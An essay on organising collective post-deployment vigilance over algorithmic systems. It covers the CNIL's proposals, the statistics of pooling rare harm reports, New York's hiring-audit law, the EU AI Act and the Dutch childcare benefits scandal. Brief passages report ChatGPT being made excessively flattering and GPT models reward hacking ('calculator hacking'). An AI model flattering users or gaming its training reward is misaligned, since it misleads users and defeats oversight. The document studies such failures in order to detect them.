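# Organising Collective Vigilance over Algorithmic Systems

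## What collective vigilance means and why it has to be collective

Collective vigilance is the organised watching of algorithmic systems while they are in use, shared among the people who build them, the organisations that run them, the people they affect, researchers and public authorities. An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, recommends, decides or generates, together with the people and procedures around it. Examples include a program that sorts job applications, a model that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks, and a chatbot. Makers test such systems before release, but some harms appear only afterwards, when many people use a system in ways and places its makers never tried. The practical question is which institutions can keep watching for years and get a system changed when something goes wrong.

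The idea comes from France. In 2017 the CNIL, the country's data protection authority, ran a public debate on algorithms and artificial intelligence under a new legal duty to lead reflection on the ethics of digital technology. About 3,000 people took part in 45 events organised by 60 partners, according to the CNIL's English summary, *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017). The full report, published that December, proposed two founding principles, fairness and vigilance.

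### The CNIL's argument

Fairness (*loyauté*) is the substantive principle. It requires whoever runs an algorithm not to use it against the interests of its users, as consumers or as citizens. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, makes this hard to guarantee. A learned system can discriminate without its designers' knowledge, so their good faith is not enough to protect people. The CNIL added vigilance as a principle of method, a way of working that does not depend on the designers knowing what their system does.

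The CNIL concluded that individual vigilance erodes as algorithmic systems spread, and that society therefore has to organise a collective kind. Learning systems evolve, and a single model can affect a great many people at once, so effects may emerge that nobody could predict at the outset. Responsibility is also divided, because one company collects data, another trains a model on them, a third buys and deploys the result, and someone else uses it. The CNIL compared this to subcontracting, where each participant feels less responsible and may not know what the whole chain produces. The data scientist at the start, for example, cannot see what the last buyer does. People also trust machines too much, believing they are infallible and free of human bias, a danger that a French commission had already pointed out in the 1970s.

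The CNIL drew these conclusions from a debate and did not measure the erosion it described. Its point about change has held up, though in a slightly different form. Many of today's chatbots do not learn from each conversation, but their makers adjust or replace them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehaviour across four OpenAI deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates often changed more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions it gave the models, which may explain part of this, but whatever the cause, the system's behaviour changed while people were using it.

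Other regulators quickly took up the principle. The CNIL co-wrote the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The declaration's second principle is "continued attention and vigilance" and joint responsibility along "the whole chain of actors".

The CNIL's most concrete proposal was a national platform for auditing algorithms. Some French authorities could already do such work. In 2015 the financial markets regulator relied on an analysis of a trading algorithm called Soap when it ruled against Euronext Paris and the trading firm Virtu. Other regulators had no capacity and were turning to the CNIL for help. The platform would list the state's experts and tools and connect them. Its auditors could sometimes work without source code, by checking a system's past results or by feeding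 it fictitious profiles and comparing the answers. Either a public corps of experts or accredited private firms could do the testing.

At a citizens' day in Montpellier, 84% of participants favoured an independent body that would run scientific tests on algorithms, as happens with medicines before sale. But the platform was a plan for examining systems, and it did not specify who would receive complaints from the public or order a system switched off. Elsewhere, the report recommends that companies watch continuously for problems that could not be seen at the start, perhaps through ethics committees or networks within an industry. It also recalls a 2015 proposal by France's national digital council for a body with an open space where people could report malfunctions. The CNIL did not combine these ideas into one arrangement or say whether most of them should be required by law or left to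 voluntary effort.

### Known harms and unforeseen impacts

The call for collective vigilance covers known phenomena that people want to prevent. It also covers impacts that people may not have imagined at the start, but that could arise at any time because of the systems' scale and changeability.

A known harm is a kind of harm that someone had documented before the system went into use, so people can prepare for it. For example, an employer may worry that its screening software rejects women more often than men. Before switching the software on, the employer can decide to test it with pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in sex. It can also set the largest gap it will accept, in percentage points, and a rule that the software is switched off above that threshold until someone has repaired it. An audit platform suits this kind of task well, but it remains uncertain whether anybody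 runs the test and obeys the rule.

No one can write a test in advance for an unforeseen impact, an effect that nobody had planned to look for when the system went into use. The first people to experience it may not have a word for it. They need a way to report it in their own words, because a fixed form will not have a category that fits. Someone has to bring these reports together, and someone has to be free to ask questions that earlier checks did not include.

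Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that reports from ordinary users are good at surfacing such "unknown unknowns". In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a problem OpenAI had not identified beforehand. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Luck played a large part, because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. A fault that affects a small group or makes dull reading is less likely to attract such attention.

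The boundary between known harms and unforeseen impacts shifts. Once people have documented an unforeseen impact, it is a known harm for every later system, and the makers of those systems can no longer say it surprised them.

### What a trial before release can miss

A maker's trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 100,000, and the maker runs a trial with 10,000 users. Each user has a 0.99999 chance of avoiding the harm, so the chance that all 10,000 avoid it is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90.5%. The trial has only about a 9.5% chance of showing even one case. The maker would need about 300,000 users to raise that chance to 95%.

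Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They therefore put the same query to a model repeatedly and measure how often the bad behaviour appears, since a query that looks safe after one try may fail once in a thousand tries. The highest of these failure rates grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are useful, but each one requires somebody to have named the behaviour first.

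Williams and colleagues go further towards finding faults that nobody has yet identified. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for problems. Looking back, they found that this method would have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The fault, "calculator hacking", is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut. Some faults that were once unforeseeable can therefore now be found in advance.

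The method also has clear limits. It predicted calculator hacking in the later GPT-5.4 at 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at least about 3 times in 100,000, so a failure in 1 in 100,000 conversations falls below that threshold. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, the same chance as for the harm in the trial above. The method also simulates only a single reply, so it is hard to find harms that build up over weeks of conversation or happen after the user has closed the window.

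### Five functions

Whatever testing leaves over, people have to catch in use. Any arrangement for doing so must perform five functions, whoever performs them.

- Notice: someone sees an effect and suspects the system. Software does much of this work but not all. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, and not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.
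- Report: that person tells someone in a position to do something about it. For this there has to be an address. The CNIL wanted every company and public body to name the team responsible for an algorithm that handles personal data, and to publish its contact details.
- Pool: reports from separate places reach one place, where someone compares them.
- Investigate: someone with access to the system and its records finds out whether it caused the harm, and how.
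- Act: someone with the power to do so changes the system, restricts it or withdraws it, and warns the people affected.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists similar capacities: observing systems, detecting harms, preserving evidence, notifying people, and altering or withdrawing the system. Preserving evidence is part of investigation here, and it is easy to neglect. An investigator needs logs of what users and the system did, and the organisation's records of who approved which change. Without them, the investigator cannot follow up a good report.

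Different bodies can carry out different functions, but a missing function can waste the work done before it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, collects complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank concerned, which must respond. The complaints sit in one database, but the procedure settles them one at a time. Academic researchers who analysed the complaints together found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had followed from such patterns. They contrast this with FairFare, a project that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers to compute averages. Its figures helped drivers to organise and contributed to legislation.

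Who runs the pool also matters. A provider, the company that develops the system, knows what it changed and when, and can repair the fault itself, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body such as a regulator or a charity knows little beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the system, though it can bring legal or public pressure. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, has more control than an outside body but less than a provider. A hospital, for example, can tell its doctors how to use a tool and press the supplier for changes.

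### Why one watcher is not enough

Suppose 100 deployers each put the system into use with 10,000 users. The harm discussed earlier, which affects 1 user in 100,000, would then be expected to occur 10 times among the million users. Each deployer has about a 90.5% chance of seeing no cases, a 9% chance of seeing one, and a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more. Roughly nine organisations will therefore see a single odd event, and each can reasonably put it down to bad luck because the evidence is spread across the deployers and no one organisation has enough of it.

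If they report to a common pool, and three similar reports are enough for someone to look into them, the outcome depends on how many cases reach the pool.

| Share of cases reported to the pool | Reports expected | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 99.7% |
| Half | 5 | 88% |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 46% |
| A tenth | 1 | 8% |

With a tenth of the cases reported, the pool would need five million users, and five times the injuries, to get back to 88%.

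This reason for collective vigilance is separate from the CNIL's worry that people stop paying attention. In the example, no one can recognise the pattern alone, even though everyone pays perfect attention.

The arithmetic assumes that cases fall evenly and independently, and that people in different places recognise them as the same problem. If the harm mainly affects patients with a rare condition, a specialist clinic may see several cases at once and not need to pool them with others. Pooling may also be unnecessary for a harm that affects 1 user in 100, since every deployer would have about a hundred cases. But only a comparison across many applicants can reveal discrimination, however common it is, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

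Even a provider that runs its system on its own servers does not have the whole pool of evidence. Williams and colleagues could examine about 1.3 million conversations, but left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on the models. A conversation log also does not record what the user did next. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the possible signs of harm, because these are scattered among cloud companies, developers and the applications built on top.

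### Signals, denominators and near misses

Three matching reports are a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation but doesn't prove anything. The number three is only an illustration. If the same misfortune often befalls people who never used the system, three reports among a million users are not evidence of a new harm, so the investigator has to estimate how many cases would occur by chance alone. Drug safety monitors face this problem every day. Requiring more reports before investigating reduces false alarms, but more people come to harm in the meantime.

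Counts of reports are treacherous for a further reason. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes the amount of use, the harm per use and people's willingness to report. In the example, with half the cases reported:

1,000,000 users × 1/100,000 harmed × 1/2 reported = 5 reports

Suppose ten reports arrive the next year. The number of users may have doubled, the system may have become twice as dangerous, or a newspaper story may have prompted every victim to come forward. Only the second would mean that the system has got worse. Telling these explanations apart requires dividing harms by the amount of use, which companies rarely publish. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating use and harm separately from whatever sources exist, then comparing one period with the next. If the same share of victims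 reports in both periods, that unknown share cancels out. The researchers advise giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred and experts cannot narrow it.

Someone who sees one strange result may not report it because they are unsure it counts as harm when they don't know whether others have seen it too. Participants in a study cited by Dai and colleagues described this doubt. Different groups may also report at different rates, so even a large pool of reports can miss the people worst affected.

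Collecting near misses is one way to get more evidence before more people are harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a nurse spots in time. If each harm in the example comes with nine near misses that people could recognise, the million users produce about 100 events instead of 10. Even if only a tenth of those events reach the pool, the chance of at least three reports rises from 8% to 99.7%. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for treating near misses as data about the health of a whole deployment. Other high-risk fields collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI, and definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count.

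People have little reason to report a near miss, particularly when the mistake was partly their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems in other fields accept anonymous or confidential reports for this reason. When a report is anonymous, however, the investigator may have no way to go back and ask what happened.

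## Hiring and work-management software: audits and monitoring duties

Employers use software to sort applications, score interviews and rank staff for promotion. Taxi and food delivery platforms also use it to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. The best-known danger is discrimination. A model trained on an employer's past decisions can reproduce the preferences behind them. Regulators know what to look for, so this should be one of the easier cases for collective vigilance.

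New York City requires a yearly test of hiring software, with published results. The EU's AI Act instead requires vendors and employers to monitor tools while they are in use and report serious incidents. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, platforms must review the effects of their software together with workers' representatives.

### New York's yearly audit

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144 of 2021, the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications it assesses.

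The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men to the next round:

(30/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. The tool in the example falls well below that, but the employer could keep using it because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law requires no action on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

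A ratio means little without the number of people in each group. If a tool treated both sexes alike and passed 40% of each, a gap as wide as the one above would arise by chance in about 1 audit in 200 with 100 people in each group, and in about half of audits with 10 in each. The department has set no standard of statistical significance. An auditor who thinks an employer has too few records may use test data, as long as the summary explains where they came from. The department has no other requirements for test data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their experience of building software for these audits, and list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the matters that other cities should handle better.

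An employer may also rely on an audit that combines its records with those of other employers using the same tool, even if they hire for quite different jobs. This gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose the employer in the example joins nine others, each of which passes 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Together they pass 480 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.96. Someone also has to look at each employer separately to find a harm that occurs at only one of them.

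The rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) cites the law as an example of how unsettled these questions still are in AI auditing generally.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies lease the same program for ranking CVs. The first needs an audit because it interviews the twenty highest scorers. The second tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with experience, so it doesn't need one. An applicant to both would see no difference, and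 nobody outside the second company can check how much weight its recruiters actually give the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for signs of compliance about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 audits from the first six months.

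The missing reports do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, or may have decided theirs falls outside the definition. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit they are afraid to post. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders cannot tell from the posted reports how many employers are breaking the law.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also has good reason to keep the audit private, or to describe its hiring process in a way that takes the tool out of scope. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools in use. The city does not collect them in one place, so anyone who wants to compare them has to search employers' websites one by one.

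### Enforcement by complaint

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. Its guide asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but the notice to candidates need not include the name, and a candidate who never received a notice may not know that a tool exists. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaint to the department.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Two accounts of the review agree on the main points: *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, from a consultancy that advises on such audits. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to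 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, about employers with published audits, so its check left out employers that had published none.

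The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Most test complaints had been misrouted, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding offenders without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

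Pressure on the department grew in 2026. In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside it, with an online portal for complaints about algorithms in hiring, housing, credit and city services (Hoodline, 2026). In November, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, forecast more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. Inspectors with time to spare could ask how employers that have posted nothing use their software, which applicants and researchers have no power to do.

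### One hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, which creates duties for both the provider and the deployer. Suppose a Spanish vendor sells CV-ranking software to supermarket chains in Spain, France and Italy. After some months, recruiters at one chain notice that hardly any women over fifty reach an interview.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the vendor to run a post-market monitoring system that collects, documents and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its life, in proportion to the risks. The data may come from the supermarkets or from elsewhere. A good system would have each chain send in monthly selection rates by sex and age for the vendor to compare, though the Act does not prescribe such figures. Chapter IX of the original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, listing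 what each must contain. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 later gave vendors more freedom over what to collect by replacing this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

Under Article 26, the supermarket must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and monitor how the tool behaves. It must also tell applicants that such a tool makes or assists decisions about them. If the chain has reason to think the tool endangers people's fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. An employer in New York has no such duty under Local Law 144. The chain must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a pattern takes a year of hiring to notice.

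If the bias breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as equality law, it is a serious incident. The chain must then inform the vendor immediately, then the authority. The vendor must also report the incident under Article 73 to the authority in each country where it occurred. It must do this once it has established that the tool caused or probably caused the incident, and by a deadline that depends on what happened.

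| Kind of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Others, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The vendor in the example would normally have 15 days to report the incident. If the tool has harmed women in several countries, the case may count as a widespread infringement, and the vendor would have two days. The period begins when the vendor or the supermarket becomes aware of the incident. That moment is clear enough after a death, but it is harder to identify for this kind of discrimination, which is a statistical pattern. A recruiter may suspect it months before anyone calculates a ratio, and a lawyer may take longer still to decide whether the ratio shows a breach of the law.

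After reporting, the vendor has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before making any change to the tool that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and in serious cases it can order the tool off the market. It must also inform the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies.

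Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that an equality body can obtain the vendor's or employer's documents by asking the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company where necessary. If one company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office supervises that company instead of the national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose fines.

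### A postponed protection

Applicants mostly cannot rely on these duties yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring tools and the other uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 26 is in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which kept its original date, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk. A vendor can therefore argue that it has no high-risk tool to monitor or incidents to report until December 2027.

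If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Until then, the vendor can keep selling copies. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives private vendors a reason to leave old designs alone, and its reach will depend heavily on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

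Reporting instructions are also late. The Act called for guidance on serious incidents by August 2025, and the European Commission (2025) issued a draft and a reporting template that September. The draft explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty fits with other EU reporting laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The final version had not appeared by summer 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then only a handful of countries, including Italy and Ireland, had given the Commission a contact point for their supervisors.

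### Platform work and the two-yearly evaluation

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, aims to protect more than 28 million people who work through digital platforms, according to EU figures cited in *A window of opportunity at risk*. Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate the effects of decisions that their software makes or supports, including the effects on working conditions and equal treatment. They must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, including changing or abandoning the software where appropriate.

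Here the platform and the workers' representatives have to examine how the software's decisions affect people, which is a broader task than the New York auditor's calculation of prescribed ratios. A delivery company's software might, for example, offer fewer jobs to riders who turned down work during a heatwave. Ratios by sex or race might look normal, but riders who compared experiences could take the matter to their representatives, who could insist on examining it. Much depends on who those representatives are, and riders who seldom meet may have nobody to speak for them. The company also runs the evaluation and holds the data, and two years is a long wait for a rider who is losing income.

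Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they moved slowly. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the key Czech provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that the German government had published no draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, asked it for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had not yet begun. Even where a country met the deadline, a platform may not finish its first evaluation until late 2028, so there is no record yet of how well these evaluations work.

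### Cost, scope and liability

The EU has largely accepted the complaint that such duties cost too much. Regulation 2026/1744 lists several reasons for delaying them, including late technical standards, late national authorities and a compliance burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. The amendment also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. According to the amendment, the level of protection stays the same, but that is hard to accept in the case of someone who applies for a job in 2027, because the duties arrive 16 months late. The better defence of the delay is that, without standards or supervisors, vendors would have spent money on compliance that no one was ready to check. In New York, a vendor can arrange one independent audit for many customers, which spreads the cost but brings back the problem of averages.

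Employers and their critics have much the same complaint about the scope of New York's law. DLA Piper calls the decision whether the law covers a tool "highly fact-specific", and advises employers to take stock of all their hiring software. A comment from the Future of Privacy Forum, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), had already asked for clearer audit requirements. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises the law's definition of a covered tool because it leaves companies to judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

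The AI Act handles this somewhat better because its classification starts from a tool's purpose, not the weight a recruiter gives its score. A provider may still conclude that its tool poses too little risk to count as high-risk, but it must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Tools that profile people cannot be exempted this way. Researchers could then at least count the exemptions, which they cannot do in New York.

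Liability is the hardest of the three objections to answer. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a federal case or a private lawsuit can cost much more. For some employers, it is therefore cheaper not to find out whether their tools are biased. A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for employers that publish their audits, would weaken this incentive, but no federal body had offered one when Wright and colleagues wrote. A generous safe harbour would also protect employers that keep using tools they know to be biased. The AI Act avoids some of the difficulty by requiring incident reports to go to an authority but not to be published, though applicants and researchers then learn less.

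Employers can fairly object that New York holds them responsible for software they did not build. Most lease it, and they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the model or its training data. The city put the duty on employers because it has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The AI Act can impose duties on both employers and vendors, and a vendor that has to monitor its own product cannot claim that it lacks access.

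### Harms that are not on the list

The audit required by New York's Local Law 144 does not cover age, so it would have missed the first case of biased hiring software settled by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, used software that automatically rejected older applicants. According to the agency's court complaint, one applicant exposed the rule in March 2020, when she applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. A single applicant could detect the rule because it was so crude. The agency sued in May 2022 and settled in August 2023.

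Subtler rules are harder to catch. *Pramana* (2026) cites research by Fuller and colleagues on software that counts an employment gap or an unusual qualification against an applicant, which disadvantages carers, veterans and people with disabilities. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for work, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men have a career gap. Suppose also that the software passes 10% of those with a gap and 50% of everyone else.

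- Women: 6 + 220 = 226 of 500, or 45.2%
- Men: 4 + 230 = 234 of 500, or 46.8%

The impact ratio by sex is 0.97, which looks excellent. For people with a career gap, it is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. An auditor who thought to test for career gaps could easily find this, but New York's rules permit such tests without requiring them.

Article 72 gives the vendor a better chance of finding a rule that penalises career gaps, because the monitoring duty is not confined to a few named groups and the vendor can compare data from many employers. Someone at the vendor would still have to think to check for career gaps. Even then, the vendor might not have to report the rule, since equality law does not protect people with career gaps as such. A carer or a disabled applicant would have to show that the rule discriminated against them indirectly.

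Of the three laws, the Platform Work Directive is the most likely to reveal an unlisted harm, because representatives of those affected take part in the evaluation. Rejected applicants for ordinary jobs have no such representatives and do not know one another. A complaints portal like the one in Won's bill could collect their accounts if it accepted complaints from people who cannot name the software and if its staff could obtain the employer's records.

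## Dutch childcare benefits: warnings that did not stop the system

Unlike rejected job applicants, who seldom learn that software played a part in the decision, parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew that something had gone wrong, because the tax service was demanding money that many of them did not have. The tax service wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

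The scandal had causes beyond the algorithm that people often blame. The tax service's algorithm discriminated against foreigners, but officials also searched for fraud manually, and the repayment rules turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

### How the tax service chose claims to check

About 583,000 households receive Dutch childcare benefit. The tax service pays it in advance, before anyone can check the claim, and recovers overpayments later, which makes fraud fairly easy. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax service had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

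In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to pick out claims that might contain errors. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), described the model in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

- Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims.
- The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and whether the claimant was Dutch.
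- It gave the claim a score between 0 and 1. The more the claim resembled the incorrect examples, the higher the score.
- Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, without being able to see why the model had picked them.
- In the meantime the tax service could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents.

A foreign nationality raised the score, but was not enough on its own to make it high. The AP found records of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax service said it dated from 2013. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not consider. The AP concluded that the indicator was discriminatory and that less intrusive data would have been enough for the tax service's purposes.

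The finance minister later explained that officials had included nationality because of what earlier checks had found. Such findings can mislead when officials check one group more than another. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents claim, and 10% of each group make a mistake. If officials check 50 of the Dutch claims and 200 of the foreign ones, they should find about 5 mistakes among the Dutch and 20 among the foreign parents. Anyone who assumes that the unchecked claims are correct will conclude that foreign parents make four times as many mistakes. Checking a random 100 claims from each group would correct this, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland* (2024) has a chapter on random samples in such systems. The tax service kept no records of how it trained the model before March 2016, so nobody can now find out whether the early versions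 went wrong in this way.

Nationality also played a part outside the model. A team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud, often around particular childcare providers. In July 2013 the benefits office ordered a monthly count of claims by nationality, to spot sudden rises. In two investigations staff requested the details of every claimant with a certain nationality.

It is hard to say how many families got into trouble because of the model. One employee told the AP that caseworkers received each month's 100 highest-scoring claims. That is about 7,200 claims in six years, far fewer than the number of parents accused. But the tax service also said it checked practically every claim scoring above 0.8, which could have been many more.

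### All-or-nothing recovery

The model could delay a payment, but it did not set the size of the debt. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the tax service held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit that year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The parent receives €10,000 in benefit and should pay the other €2,000, but pays only €1,800. The €200 shortfall is one sixtieth of the costs, so under a proportionate rule the tax service would recover one sixtieth of the benefit, about €167. Instead, it would demand all €10,000. It also refused payment plans to many parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

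The statute did not clearly require this. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax service's reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Chermaine Leysner's case began in 2012, a year before the tax service started using the model, and shows that a family could be ruined without it. Leysner was a student with three children under six when the tax service wrote to her demanding that she repay her benefit going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The bill came to more than €100,000, and the ordeal lasted nine years.

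### Who knew and who could have acted

Parents were the first to know that something was wrong. They could object to the tax service and then go to court, but judges applied the all-or-nothing rule. Each family saw only its own case, while childcare providers could compare many. In 2016 a childminder agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax service was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm when half its parents, almost all of foreign origin, lost their benefit, as Nextens recounts from reporting by RTL Nieuws and Trouw. The providers had found a pattern by accident but had no power over the tax service. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, took up the families' cases.

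In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers could have acted at once but did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020.

The AP received a tip-off about nationality data in April 2017 and a similar one in July. When it asked the tax service, the service replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The AP had the power to demand documents and inspect offices, but it did not visit the benefits office until 25 April 2019, 21 months later. That month the head of the office admitted that the reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

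In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, reported on 232 of the families. The Ombudsman found the tax service's approach disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. But the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the tax service did not compensate the families at the time.

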